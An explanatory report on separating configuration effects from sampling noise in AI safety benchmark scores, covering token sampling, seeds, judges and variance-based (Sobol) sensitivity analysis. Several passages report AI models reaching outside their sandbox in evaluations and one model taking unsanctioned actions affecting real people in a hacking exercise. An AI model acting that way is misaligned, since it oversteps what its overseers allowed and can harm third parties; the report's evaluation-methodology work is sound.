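# Separating configuration effects from sampling noise in AI safety evaluation scores

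## Safety scores, random seeds and the sources of spread

A safety benchmark is a set of test prompts or scenarios, called items, that evaluators use to measure how often an AI model behaves harmfully. A judge, either a second AI model or a simpler program, labels each response as safe or harmful. The score is usually the share of items labeled harmful. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and outsiders use them to compare models.

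The same model can get different scores on the same benchmark. Part of the difference comes from the evaluator's choices, such as the wording of the instructions, the judge, or the program that extracts an answer from the response. Each choice is a factor, and a full set of choices is a configuration. Another part comes from chance. A language model's words depend partly on random draws, so a second run with the same configuration gives somewhat different responses. Variance-based sensitivity analysis, a method from computer simulation, can measure both parts on one scale if the analyst treats the source of the random draws as one more input. The shares of variance it computes are called Sobol indices.

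Two scores from late 2026 are a good test of whether a reader can do without such a measurement. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered the November release of a model by the AI company Anthropic. A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment that an AI agent is supposed to stay inside. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, over more than 1,800 scenarios, Claude Mythos 5.2 used material from outside the sandbox in 3.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Claude Mythos 5 in 39%. The fall from 39% is large enough to believe without statistics. But the gap between the two newer models is only three or four scenarios out of 1,800, and whether it would appear again in a second run depends on how the responses are generated and labeled.

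### From a test prompt to a score

Suppose that in one test item a user asks how to get into a neighbour's locked shed. The evaluator's software first puts the request into a template, which adds a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) and perhaps rules for the answer's format. It then splits the whole text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

The model turns this string of tokens into a raw score for every token that could come next. The vocabulary typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain. A standard formula converts the raw scores z into probabilities:

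p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the evaluator chooses. Suppose that only two tokens have any real chance of opening the response, "Sorry" with a raw score of 2 and "First" with a raw score of 0. At temperature 1, "Sorry" has a probability of 88% and "First" 12%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the probability of "First" to 2%, and increasing the temperature to 2 raises it to 27%. The model's raw scores are the same in all three cases.

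The software draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the string, and the model then computes new scores for the longer string. This repeats until the response ends. Early draws matter a good deal because every later draw depends on them. A response that opens with "Sorry" will probably refuse, and one that opens with "First" will probably give instructions. Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10^93 different 20-token continuations for a vocabulary of 50,000.

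A judge then labels the finished response. If the judge is itself a language model, it also samples its verdict token by token, so it can give the same response different labels on two readings. The score also depends on the choice of labelling rule. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a rule from Anthropic's documentation of Mythos 5.2 for measuring whether the model treats a situation as a test. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and the published figure is the share of transcripts that score 6 or higher. A transcript that the judge could score either 5 or 6 therefore counts fully or not at all. The definition of the offence can matter even more. On Siren, a related Anthropic test, Faisal reports that the newest models reached outside their sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios but used what they found in a clearly unjustified way in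 only 0.6% to 1.6%.

Finally, averaging over all items gives the score, with a harmful response counted as 1 and a safe one as 0. A run is one pass over all the items in one configuration. A repeat is another response or run in the same configuration, with fresh random draws.

### What a seed does

Computers normally make random draws with a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces a sequence of numbers that look random but are fully determined by a starting number, the seed. To draw a token, the software can divide the range from 0 to 1 among the candidate tokens in proportion to their probabilities, then choose the token whose share contains the next number in the sequence. In the shed example at temperature 1, "Sorry" covers 0 to 0.88 and "First" covers the rest, so a draw of 0.91 gives "First". At temperature 0.5, "Sorry" covers 0 to 0.98, so the same draw gives "Sorry".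 The effect of a given seed on a response therefore depends on the configuration.

Restarting the generator with the same seed reproduces the same sequence and therefore the same response. According to Hydari and Iqbal, this holds only if the model's weights, input text, decoding procedure (the rule for picking tokens) and numerical environment also stay the same. They compare this to a Monte Carlo simulation, which can be described as random and still be replayed exactly. Unlike the value of a factor such as temperature, the size of a seed has no meaning. Seed 42 is no closer to seed 43 than to seed 9,000, and no seed is better or more typical than another.

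As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one. Software treats a temperature of zero as greedy decoding, which picks the token with the highest score at every step and uses no random numbers. In principle, greedy decoding therefore needs no seed, and one response per item is enough. However, ICLR Blogposts' *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models* reviews tests in which ChatGPT, at temperature zero, gave inconsistent answers to identical programming requests because of the hardware and software that serve the model.

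In a safety evaluation, greedy decoding can also miss rare harmful responses that users will sometimes see if the product runs at a higher temperature. In the shed example, greedy decoding always opens with "Sorry", while 12 users in 100 at temperature 1 would see a response that opens with "First".

Temperature can also change the noise without changing the average. In one experiment covered in the same review, GPT-3.5 answered a 100-question exam at a range of temperatures. Between 0 and 1, its accuracy stayed level while its wording grew steadily more varied. Above 1, its accuracy fell, approaching zero near 1.6. Safety scores may not stay level over the same range, because GPT-3.5 is an old model and the exam measured accuracy rather than harmfulness. But the experiment shows that an evaluator who compares only average scores at two temperatures can miss a change in how much individual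 responses vary.

Training also uses random seeds, which set a network's initial weights and the order of its training data. Training the same model again with another seed would produce a slightly different model. Safety evaluations of a released model test one finished set of weights, so they cannot measure this source of spread.

### Where spread enters

Hydari and Iqbal classify the variability of AI agents by the layer where it enters. The table adapts their typology to benchmarks, with separate rows for the judge and the choice of items.

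| Source of spread | What differs between two scores | What holds it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Token draws | The wording and content of responses | The same seed, with everything else unchanged |
| Judge draws | The label on an identical response | A seed for the judge, or a greedy judge |
| Choice of items | The prompts or scenarios in the benchmark | Reuse of one list of items |
| Configuration | System prompt, temperature, judge model, answer parser | Reuse of one complete configuration |
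| Serving hardware and software | Small numerical differences in the token scores | Control over batching and numerical routines, more feasible on one's own machines than on a hosted service |
| Environment (agents only) | Web pages, databases, clock time, replies from tools | Snapshots, mock tools or recorded replies |

The word "sampling" applies to two of these rows, which are easy to confuse. Programmers of language models use it to mean drawing tokens. The variation this causes while the configuration and the items stay fixed is sampling noise, which can be seen by running the evaluation with fresh seeds. The items are also a sample, in the sense pollsters use. A benchmark with 200 harmful requests contains only some of the requests its makers could have written, and the resulting uncertainty is item-sampling error. Repeating all 200 prompts a thousand times would shrink the sampling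 noise almost to nothing but would not change the item-sampling error.

Agents add a loop in which software reads the model's output as an action, such as a search or a command, carries it out, and feeds the result back to the model in the next prompt. One different token early on can change the command, its result and the steps that follow. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent that, for the same message, asks a clarifying question in one run, checks the account in another and recommends escalation to a human in a third. Fixing the seed helps only while the agent's surroundings stay the same, and a web page, for example, can change between runs.

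A real test of an agent produced that kind of divergence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a connection to the open internet. In nine of 43 attempts, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The difference between those nine attempts and the other 34 could have come from random token sampling, the live internet, or settings that differed between attempts, and the count alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

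Configuration effects can be large. ICLR Blogposts cite work, mostly on older models, in which changing the spacing, capitals or brackets in a prompt moved accuracy by up to 76%. Wording also affects recent models. Faisal reports that on the Siren test, removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or that told it to search thoroughly and report what it had checked, lowered the rate of reaching outside the sandbox by 23 to 26 points in five of six models. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate by at most 6 points.

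### Variance and standard error

Variance measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its mean, by averaging their squared distances from it. Suppose five runs in one configuration, each with a fresh seed, give harmful-response rates of 2%, 2%, 4%, 6% and 6%. The mean is 4%, and the squared distances are 4, 4, 0, 4 and 4, which add up to 16. Statisticians divide this sum by one less than the number of runs, because the mean was calculated from the same runs and is therefore slightly too close to them. Dividing by four gives a variance of 4. Its square root, 2 percentage points, is the standard deviation, the typical distance of a single run from the mean.

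The standard error instead measures how far the average would typically move if someone repeated the whole exercise. For independent runs, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 2/√5, or about 0.9 points. Four times as many runs would halve it.

If labels are yes-or-no and a share p of n independent items ends in failure, the variance of a single label is p(1 − p) and the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,800 scenarios and one response to each, the standard error is 0.41 points at a rate of 3.1% and 0.42 points at 3.3%. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here about 0.59 points, so the observed gap of 0.2 points is about a third of one standard error. Two models with identical true rates would show a gap at least that large in roughly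 three comparisons out of four. By the same arithmetic, the fall from 39% to 3.1% is about 29 standard errors.

That calculation assumes that the two models' failures are independent. If both models faced the same scenarios, they probably failed on some of the same ones, which makes the comparison more precise. Suppose Mythos 5.2 failed on 56 scenarios and Opus 5.5 on 59, with 50 in common. Only the other 15 scenarios distinguish the models, and the standard error of the difference drops to √15/1,800, or about 0.22 points, which is still at least as large as the gap.

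The shortcut also does not distinguish between the two kinds of sampling. Suppose two models each have a failure rate of 3%. The first has a 3% chance of failing on each of the 1,800 scenarios, while the second always fails on the same 54 and never on the others. One run of each gives about the same score, and the formula gives the same standard error, 0.40 points. A second run with fresh seeds would distinguish them. The first model would again fail on about 54 scenarios, but only one or two would be the same as before, and its score would shift a little. The second model would get exactly the same score, because all the uncertainty in its score comes from which scenarios the benchmark contains. Real models fall somewhere between these two, and one response per scenario is not enough to show where.

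To establish that the 0.2-point gap is real, a reader would therefore need to know the number of responses per scenario, both models' results on each scenario, and how far the scenarios are variations on a few themes. Faisal gives neither repeats nor error bars. Siren's roughly 1,700 scenarios come from only 26 sandbox environments, and if the 1,800 here have a similar structure, they carry less information than 1,800 unrelated tests would. The judge's error rate also matters because failures are so rare. A judge that wrongly flags one safe response in 200 adds about nine false failures to each model's total, and chance would typically move that number up or down by three, nearly the whole gap.

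Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes election-integrity results slightly below the previous model's as "within the margin of error". A margin of error covers only the sources of spread that varied in the data behind it. If the evaluation used only one system prompt and one judge, even a very narrow margin doesn't show how another prompt or judge would have affected the ranking. With scores of 3.1% and 3.3%, a wording change that affected only one model would be enough to close the gap, even with a hundredth of the effect that Anthropic measured on Siren.

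## The variance decomposition with the seed as an input

An evaluator who wants to know whether a new system prompt affects scores more than a new seed has to vary both, then divide the variance of the scores between them. Analysts first applied variance-based sensitivity analysis to simulations with no randomness.

### Dividing the variance of a deterministic model

A deterministic model Y = f(X1, ..., Xp) always gives the same output Y for the same inputs X1 to Xp. The analyst is unsure of the right value for each input, or has several defensible values, and so gives each input a probability distribution. Mohammadi, Challenor and Prieur (2022) explain in *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* that the output then varies too, even though f itself involves no chance.

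Take a benchmark with two open choices, the system prompt and the judge, and ignore sampling noise for now. The evaluator has two prompts and two judges, and uses each of them half the time. These are the harmful-response rates in the four configurations:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| Permissive prompt | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Average | 6% | 12% | 9% |

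The squared distances of the four rates from their mean of 9% are 49, 25, 1 and 121, so the variance is 49. The divisor is four rather than three because these are all the configurations, not a sample of them. The prompt moves the average rate 6 points below or above 9%, which accounts for a variance of 36. The judge moves it 3 points either way, which accounts for 9. If the two effects added up, the four rates would be 0%, 6%, 12% and 18%. The actual rates each differ from these by 2 points, which gives the remaining variance of 4. This remainder comes from an interaction between prompt and judge, since switching to judge B adds 2 points under the plain prompt but 10 under the permissive one.

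The Sobol-Hoeffding decomposition does the same for any number of inputs:

f(X1, ..., Xp) = f0 + Σ fi(Xi) + Σ fij(Xi, Xj) + ... + f12...p(X1, ..., Xp)

Here f0 is the mean of Y. The term fi(Xi) equals E[Y | Xi] − f0, where E[Y | Xi] is the average of Y over the other inputs with Xi held fixed. The term fij(Xi, Xj) is what Xi and Xj together contribute beyond f0 and their separate effects, and the later terms are defined the same way for larger groups. Each term averages to zero over any one of its inputs. If the inputs are independent, the terms are uncorrelated, so their variances sum to Var(Y).

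Dividing each of these variances by Var(Y) gives the Sobol indices. The first-order index of an input is

Si = Var(E[Y | Xi]) / Var(Y)

In the example, this share is 36/49, or 0.73, for the prompt and 9/49, or 0.18, for the judge. It is also the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the evaluator fixed that input at one value. Fixing the prompt would leave a variance of 1 with the plain prompt and 25 with the permissive one. These average 13, which is 36 less than the total variance of 49.

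The total index adds every interaction that involves the input. It comes to 40/49, or 0.82, for the prompt and 13/49, or 0.27, for the judge. A model with p inputs has 2^p − 1 separate indices, 63 for six inputs, so analysts usually report only the first-order and total index of each. There is also a direct formula for the total index:

STi = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xi)] / Var(Y)

*A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) describes the numerator as the average variance that remains once every other input is known. For the judge, this is again the 13 that remains after the choice of prompt.

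According to Mohammadi and colleagues, first-order indices are mainly useful for ranking inputs, and total indices for finding inputs that can safely be fixed at any value. A first-order index near zero does not show that an input can be safely fixed, because the input may still matter through interactions.

### Adding the seed

Many simulations use random numbers. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (Baker, Barbillon and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulation of the 2014 Ebola epidemic with about 4.5 million artificial Liberians who meet on daily schedules. The inputs set only the probability that a meeting passes on the infection, so two runs with the same inputs produce different epidemics. Testing a language model is similar, since a configuration determines only the probabilities of the model's tokens.

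Bertrand Iooss and Mathieu Ribatet proposed in 2009 to treat the source of randomness as one more input. Marrel, Iooss and colleagues (2012), in *Global sensitivity analysis of stochastic computer models with joint metamodels*, developed the idea and named this input the seed variable. The model becomes

Y = f(X, seed)

where X now stands for the whole configuration and the seed is independent of X. Since the output is fixed once both are known, f is deterministic again and the decomposition applies. It doesn't matter that neighbouring seeds give unrelated results, because the formulas only ever average over seeds.

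The share of the variance that involves the seed follows in two steps. Let m(X) = E[Y | X] be the average score over all seeds in configuration X, let v(X) = Var(Y | X) be the variance of the score across seeds in that configuration, and let μ be the overall mean. The distance of a single run from the overall mean has two parts:

Y − μ = [Y − m(X)] + [m(X) − μ]

Now square both sides and average over seeds and configurations. The square of the first bracket averages to E[v(X)], and the square of the second to Var(m(X)). The cross term, twice the product of the brackets, averages to zero, because within any one configuration the second bracket is a constant and the first averages to zero. Hence

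Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

This is the law of total variance. The remaining step is to show that its last term belongs to the seed. In the Sobol-Hoeffding decomposition of f(X, seed), some terms contain the seed and the others do not. Averaging over seeds within a configuration turns every term that contains the seed into zero and leaves the others as they were. So m(X) is the sum of the terms without the seed, and Var(m(X)) is their combined variance. The rest of Var(Y) must come from the seed's own term and all its interactions with the factors, which together make up the numerator of its total index:

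seed share = E[Var(Y | X)] / Var(Y)

Suppose the benchmark in the example has 100 items, each with the same chance of a harmful response within a configuration. By the formula p(1 − p)/n, the variance between runs is 1.96, 3.84, 9 and 16 in the four configurations, or 7.7 on average. This raises the total variance from 49 to 56.7. The prompt now accounts for 63% of the total, the judge for 16%, their interaction for 7% and the seed for 14%.

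An evaluator can estimate that 14% without setting or knowing any seeds. The quantity v(X) is the variance between repeated runs of the same configuration. If two such runs score 8% and 12%, half their squared difference is 8, and the average of such values over many pairs is v(X). The evaluator then averages v(X) over configurations. Each run only needs a fresh, independent seed, so the method also works on hosted models that don't let users set the seed.

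Zhu and Sudret (2021), in *Global sensitivity analysis for stochastic simulators based on generalized lambda surrogate models*, warn that indices involving the internal randomness generally require control of the seed. The seed's total index is an exception because its formula holds everything except the seed constant, as a repeat does. The judge's total index includes any interaction between judge and seed, so measuring it directly requires changing the judge while keeping the seed fixed. Splitting the seed's share into a main effect and interactions also requires controlling the seed.

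The seed share also depends on how many repeats are averaged into each output. Averaging over K repeats reduces the seed's contribution to the variance to E[v(X)]/K, as *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) sets out for a model of infection. With K = 5, the seed's contribution in the example falls from 7.7 to 1.54, and its share drops from 14% to 3%. Readers therefore need to know how many repeats went into each score to interpret a published seed share.

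### A test with a known answer

Marrel and colleagues tested the method on the Ishigami function, a standard benchmark for sensitivity analysis:

Y = sin(X1) + 7 sin²(X2) + 0.1 X3⁴ sin(X1)

Each input is uniform between −π and π. X3 was hidden from the analysis and served as the seed. The function is simple enough to work out the correct answer by hand. The average over X3 is (1 + π⁴/50) sin(X1) + 7 sin²(X2), which has a variance of about 10.47. The variance across X3 is about 6.75 sin²(X1), which averages 3.37. The seed share is therefore 3.37/(10.47 + 3.37), or 0.244. X3 has a first-order index of exactly zero because it only multiplies sin(X1), which averages zero. An analyst who looked only at first-order indices would therefore dismiss X3, even though it is involved in about a quarter of the variance.

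The test used 500 runs, each at a different pair of X1 and X2, with no repeats. Without repeats there is no direct way to see the variance at any one point, so Marrel and colleagues estimated it by joint modelling, which fits one statistical model to the mean m(X) and another to the dispersion v(X). Both were Gaussian processes, flexible models that predict the output at an untried point from the runs near it. The fitting had four steps:

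1. Fit the mean, on the assumption that the noise is equally strong everywhere.
2. Square each run's distance from the fitted mean, and fit the dispersion to these squares.
3. Fit the mean again, with less weight on runs in noisy regions.
4. Recompute the squares and fit the dispersion again.

The average of the fitted dispersion is the numerator of the seed share, and the fitted mean gives the first-order indices. Marrel and colleagues also tried a simpler pair of models that fits the mean with a polynomial.

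| | Exact | Gaussian processes, one fit | Gaussian processes, mean of 100 fits (standard deviation) | Polynomial, one fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index of X1 | 0.314 | 0.312 | 0.295 (0.029) | 0.319 |
| First-order index of X2 | 0.442 | 0.450 | 0.440 (0.036) | 0.296 |
| Seed share (hidden X3) | 0.244 | 0.233 | 0.222 (0.019) | 0.385 |

The single Gaussian-process fit came within 5% of the true seed share. Over 100 fresh samples of 500 runs, the estimate averaged 0.222, about 9% too low, so luck made the single fit slightly more accurate. An earlier version of the procedure, in a preprint with the same title (Iooss, Ribatet and Marrel, 2008), gave a less accurate estimate of 0.205, even with 1,000 runs.

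The polynomial could not follow the two humps of sin²(X2), so it missed 0.146 of the variance that belongs to X2. Its seed share is too high by almost the same amount, 0.141, because without repeats, whatever the fitted mean fails to explain looks like noise. Repeats avoid this error by measuring noise directly, but they leave fewer runs for exploring other configurations. Marrel and colleagues found that, within the same budget of 500 runs, doing ten repeats at each of 50 points made the estimated seed share about four times as variable. *Sensitivity Analysis in the Presence of Intrinsic Stochasticity* (Murph, Strait and colleagues, 2023) reports that statisticians disagree about how far that result generalises, and that some attribute the result to the rigid design of the comparison.

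### What a seed share means

In their second test, Marrel and colleagues applied the method to an oil reservoir. Eight numerical inputs described the rock, the fluids, the surrounding water and the position of a well. A random generator also produced a map of the porosity of one rock layer, meaning how much space it has for oil. From 1,000 simulations, they estimated that the seed behind this map had a share of 41% in the variance of the oil rate after 12 years. The strongest numerical input, the oil left in the rock after flooding with water, had a first-order index of 18%. (The published shares add up to only about 95%, probably because they come from two separately fitted models.)

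Here the seed stands for the layer's actual porosity, and a geologist who measured it could remove part of that 41%. For a model whose randomness is pure intrinsic noise, Marrel and colleagues say that the seed share has no physical meaning but still measures how stochastic the model is. Random token draws are intrinsic noise, since there is no true seed for an evaluator to discover. The share is still useful because it measures how much of the variance would remain, on average, after the evaluator had settled every choice of prompt, judge and temperature. The evaluator could reduce that remainder by running more repeats, but not by doing more research into the right configuration.

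### Other ways to handle the randomness

Treating the seed as an input is only one option, and the others can rank the same factors differently. Zhu and Sudret show this with a small model, Y = X1 + X2·Z, where X1, X2 and Z are independent standard normal variables. Z is the internal randomness, X1 shifts the output, and X2 changes how strongly the randomness affects it.

| Treatment | Question it answers | X1 | X2 |
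|---|---|---|---|
| Seed as an input (first-order indices) | How much of the variance of single runs would go if this factor were settled? | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average over seeds first | Which factor moves the long-run average? | 1 | 0 |
| Variance across seeds as the output | Which factor changes the amount of noise? | 0 | 1 |
| Separate indices for each seed | Which factor matters once the random draws are fixed? | 1/(1 + Z²), on average 0.66 | Z²/(1 + Z²), on average 0.34 |

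The seed share in this model is 0.5 and includes all of X2's influence, which comes from its interaction with Z. In a safety evaluation, a permissive prompt that raises the harmful-response rate behaves like X1, while a factor that makes scores more variable without changing their average behaves like X2. Temperature had a similar effect to X2 between 0 and 1 in the GPT-3.5 exam.

Averaging over seeds first suits an evaluator who cares only about a configuration's long-run harmful-response rate. Zhu and Sudret note that the resulting indices rank the factors in the same order as the first-order indices with the seed included. They are larger, however, because they divide by Var(m(X)) instead of Var(Y). Multiplying them by one minus the seed share gives the indices with the seed included. In the prompt-and-judge example, the prompt's index becomes 0.73 times 0.86, or 0.63. Readers need to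 check which kind a paper reports. Murph and colleagues, who simulated flow through fractured rock with several random seeds per setting, divide by Var(m(X)) for their inputs but by Var(Y) for the seed, so the two sets of indices do not add up to one.

In practice nobody can average over all seeds, and a small number of repeats gives an index somewhere between the two kinds. Kouye and Mazo (2022), in *Regularizing nested Monte Carlo Sobol' index estimators to balance the trade-off*, give the size of the error: with K repeats per configuration, the usual estimate settles at the true index multiplied by

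Var(m(X)) / (Var(m(X)) + E[v(X)]/K)

For the prompt, this gives 0.63 with one run per configuration and 0.71 with five, against a true value of 0.73. Adding configurations doesn't help, because the leftover noise still inflates the denominator. The dose-response paper corrects for this by estimating the noise variance from the repeats and subtracting it before computing the indices.

Hart, Alexanderian and Gremaud (2016), in *Efficient Computation of Sobol' Indices for Stochastic Models*, object to averaging over the noise first because it discards information. Their example is Y = μ + σW, where W is random noise, the input μ lies between 0 and 1, and the input σ lies between 1 and L + 1, so a larger L means more uncertainty about σ. After averaging over W, only μ remains, so σ gets an index of zero however large L is. Hart and colleagues instead fix the random draws, compute the indices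 of μ and σ, and repeat this for many sets of draws, which gives a distribution for each index. The average index of σ is 0.34 when L is 1 and 0.88 when L is 10.

The objection is sound if the analyst wants to know what affects individual outcomes. If the analyst wants to know what affects the long-run average, zero is the correct answer for σ, which has no effect on it. Indices computed seed by seed also require the same random draws in every configuration. Hart and colleagues could arrange this in a simulation of a biochemical clock with 15 uncertain reaction rates. They saved 200 sequences of random numbers and ran each with 400 settings of the rates, for a total of 80,000 simulations. For language models, the meaning of "the same draws" under two different prompts depends on the coupling, the rule that assigns random numbers to the two configurations.

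The remaining option is to summarise the output distribution by something other than its mean. Besides the variance, Zhu and Sudret mention quantiles and entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the output is. A developer worried about bad luck in an outside audit could analyse the 95% quantile, the harmful-response rate that only one run in 20 exceeds. The ranking of factors can change with the summary, so the evaluator should choose the summary before seeing the results. Estimating each summary takes either enough repeats per configuration or a model of the whole distribution, like the one Zhu and Sudret fit.

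Including the seed as an input is the natural way to separate configuration effects from sampling noise, because it is the only one of these treatments that puts both on the same scale.

### Assumptions

The decomposition holds for any shape of f, including abrupt jumps and strong interactions, and for factors such as judge models that have no numerical order. The noise can be stronger in some configurations than in others and need not follow a normal distribution. Many of the fitted models that Baker and colleagues review do assume normal noise, but the law of total variance does not. The method does rest on the following assumptions:

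1. The factors vary independently of one another. *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* (2024) states this as the condition for the Sobol decomposition. An evaluator who uses judge B only with the permissive prompt cannot separate the effects of the two. The seed share survives this problem, because it treats the configuration as a single block. For the individual factors, Mohammadi and colleagues recommend Shapley effects, a way of dividing credit that comes from cooperative game theory.

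2. The seed is independent of the configuration. If all runs with the plain prompt used one seed and all runs with the permissive prompt another, part of the apparent effect of the prompt would be luck.

3. Repeats are independent draws from the same distribution. A system that returned a stored response to a repeated prompt would make the noise look smaller than it is.

4. The configuration and the seed together determine the output. Anything else that changes between repeats, such as a web page an agent reads, ends up in the measured seed share. Language models can break this assumption even when nothing visible changes.

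5. The output is a single number with a finite variance above zero. A harmful-response rate cannot have infinite variance, since it lies between 0% and 100%. But if every run scores 0%, there is no variance to divide and the indices are undefined.

6. The analyst has chosen a range and a probability for the values of each factor, and the shares hold only for that choice. In the prompt-and-judge example, using the permissive prompt in one run out of ten instead of half of them would raise the seed share from 14% to 19%, although the model under test would be exactly the same.

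7. If a fitted model takes the place of repeats, it follows the mean closely. Otherwise its errors count as noise, as they did with the polynomial.

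## Choosing the score, the factors and their ranges

An evaluator can say how much of the variation in a score is noise only after choosing an output, a set of factors and a probability for each factor value. Depending on these choices, the share correctly attributed to the seed can be 98%, 20% or 5% for the same model and two prompts.

### From one response to a whole run

If an evaluator uses two system prompts equally often and finds harmful-response rates of 0.10 and 0.20, the mean rate is 0.15. Each rate is 0.05 from the mean, so the choice of prompt contributes a variance of 0.05², or 0.0025.

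Suppose first that the output is the label of a single response. The variance across seeds, p(1 − p), is 0.09 under one prompt and 0.16 under the other, for an average of 0.125. The total variance is 0.1275, so the seed accounts for 98% of it.

Now suppose the output is the score over 200 items, with one response per item and the same rate on every item. Averaging 200 independent labels cuts the noise variance to 0.125/200, or 0.000625, but leaves the prompt's contribution at 0.0025, so the seed share falls to 20%. With five responses per item, it is about 5%. For n responses in total, the share in this example is 50/(50 + n).

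The 98% means that knowing the prompt hardly helps predict whether the next response will be harmful. It isn't evidence that prompts don't affect benchmark scores, because the 20% means that most of the spread among single-run scores comes from the prompt. In real benchmarks, too, the main source of variance can differ between single grades and the benchmark score. *CyclicJudge* (2026), a study of judge bias, found that differences between scenarios were the largest source of variance in single grades on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, but that differences in the judges' average strictness made up more than 94% of the variance of the benchmark score.

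The output can also be the difference between two models' scores. If both models score 10% under one prompt and 20% under the other, the prompt accounts for 80% of the variance in each model's score but none of the variance in the difference. The sampling noise remains because the two models' tokens are drawn independently, so the seed accounts for all of the variance in the difference. An evaluator who wants to know whether a ranking is stable should therefore decompose the variance of the difference.

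### Noise that depends on the rate

For yes-or-no labels, the noise variance of a single label depends on the rate. It is about 0.01 at a rate of 1%, 0.09 at 10%, 0.16 at 20% and 0.25 at 50%, and falls at higher rates. A prompt that raises the harmful-response rate from 10% to 20% therefore also raises the noise variance by 78%.

Measuring the noise in one configuration and assuming it is the same in the others gives the wrong seed share. In the 200-item example, an evaluator who ran repeats only under the first prompt would get a seed share of 15%, while one who ran them only under the second would get 24%. An analysis that takes the variance across seeds as its output would also show that the prompt changes the noise, even though it does so only by moving the average.

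Sampling noise makes up a larger share of the variance when failures are rare. If the two prompts gave rates of 1% and 2%, the second would still be double the first, but the seed share of a 200-item score would be 75% instead of 20%. Some analysts avoid this dependence on the base rate by using the logit, the logarithm of the odds. On that scale, a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 10% to 18%. The choice of scale also changes the shares. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Prompt wording and its interactions accounted for 2.7% of the variance on the ordinary scale and 6.1% on the logit scale.

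So far every item has had the same rate. If item i has its own rate p(i), and p̄ is the average over items, the average noise variance of a response is

mean of p(i)(1 − p(i)) = p̄(1 − p̄) − variance of the p(i)

Differences between items therefore reduce the noise. Suppose that under the first prompt 40 of the 200 items have a 50% chance of a harmful response and the rest have none, and that under the second prompt 80 items have a 50% chance. The average rates are still 10% and 20%, but the noise variance per response is now 0.05 and 0.10, or 0.075 on average, and the seed share of a run's score falls from 20% to 13%. If every item always or never produced a harmful response, the seed share would be zero. So 20% is the largest seed share possible with these two average rates, provided that responses to different items are independent.

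Two tests with the same average score can differ considerably in how much difficulty varies between questions and how consistently models answer each one. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, compares two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. The models were fairly consistent on each question in "Penguins in a Table" but did much better on some questions than on others. They were less consistent on each question in "Formal Fallacies", where the questions were more alike in difficulty.

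### Items as a fixed list or as a sample

Whether differences between items add to the uncertainty depends on what the score is meant to describe. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies the law of total variance to a single response to a randomly chosen question:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

The data variance is the variance of the p(i), and the prediction variance is the average of p(i)(1 − p(i)). Wang's "prediction noise" is sampling noise in this report's terms, and Wang's "data noise" is item-sampling error. For yes-or-no labels, the two variances always add up to p̄(1 − p̄). Under the first prompt above, the prediction variance is 0.05 and the data variance is 0.04, for a total of 0.09.

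Data noise matters only if the items represent a larger set. Wang's counterexample is a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where a candidate needs to know only those. Data noise is similarly irrelevant to a developer who must block a particular list of known attack prompts. Most safety benchmarks, however, are meant to measure how a model handles harmful requests in general.

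*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls performance on the fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all potential questions similar to them "generalized accuracy". The same distinction applies to harmful-response rates. With one response per item, the standard error under the first prompt is 1.6 points (√(0.05/200)) for the rate on these 200 items and 2.1 points (√(0.09/200)) for the rate on items of this kind. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the item scores by √n, gives the second figure. According to NIST, the formula therefore makes intervals for benchmark accuracy too wide, and some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

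For the variance decomposition, this choice determines whether the item list is an input. If every run uses the same 200 items, the list is part of the function f, and the seed share is 13%. If each run draws 200 new items, the list is another source of variance, and the prompt accounts for 80% of the total, the items for 8% and the seed for 12%. Repeats with new items each time would measure the item and seed shares together. An evaluator who called the whole 20% sampling noise would overestimate how much variance extra responses to the same items would remove.

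Few evaluators can write a new benchmark for every run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, instead treats the existing questions as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" and infers the item-sampling error from how much the questions differ. In one of Miller's examples, the items' rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the data variance is 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6. Averaging K responses per item then multiplies the variance of the score by (1 + 2/K)/3. Compared with one response per item, two reduce the variance by a third and six reduce it by five ninths, but no number of responses can reduce it by more than two thirds.

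Items also often come in families, such as questions about one passage or scenarios in one sandbox environment. The independent units are then the families, not the items. Miller found that correcting for this clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage. Anthropic's Siren test could need a similar correction because its scenarios share a few environments.

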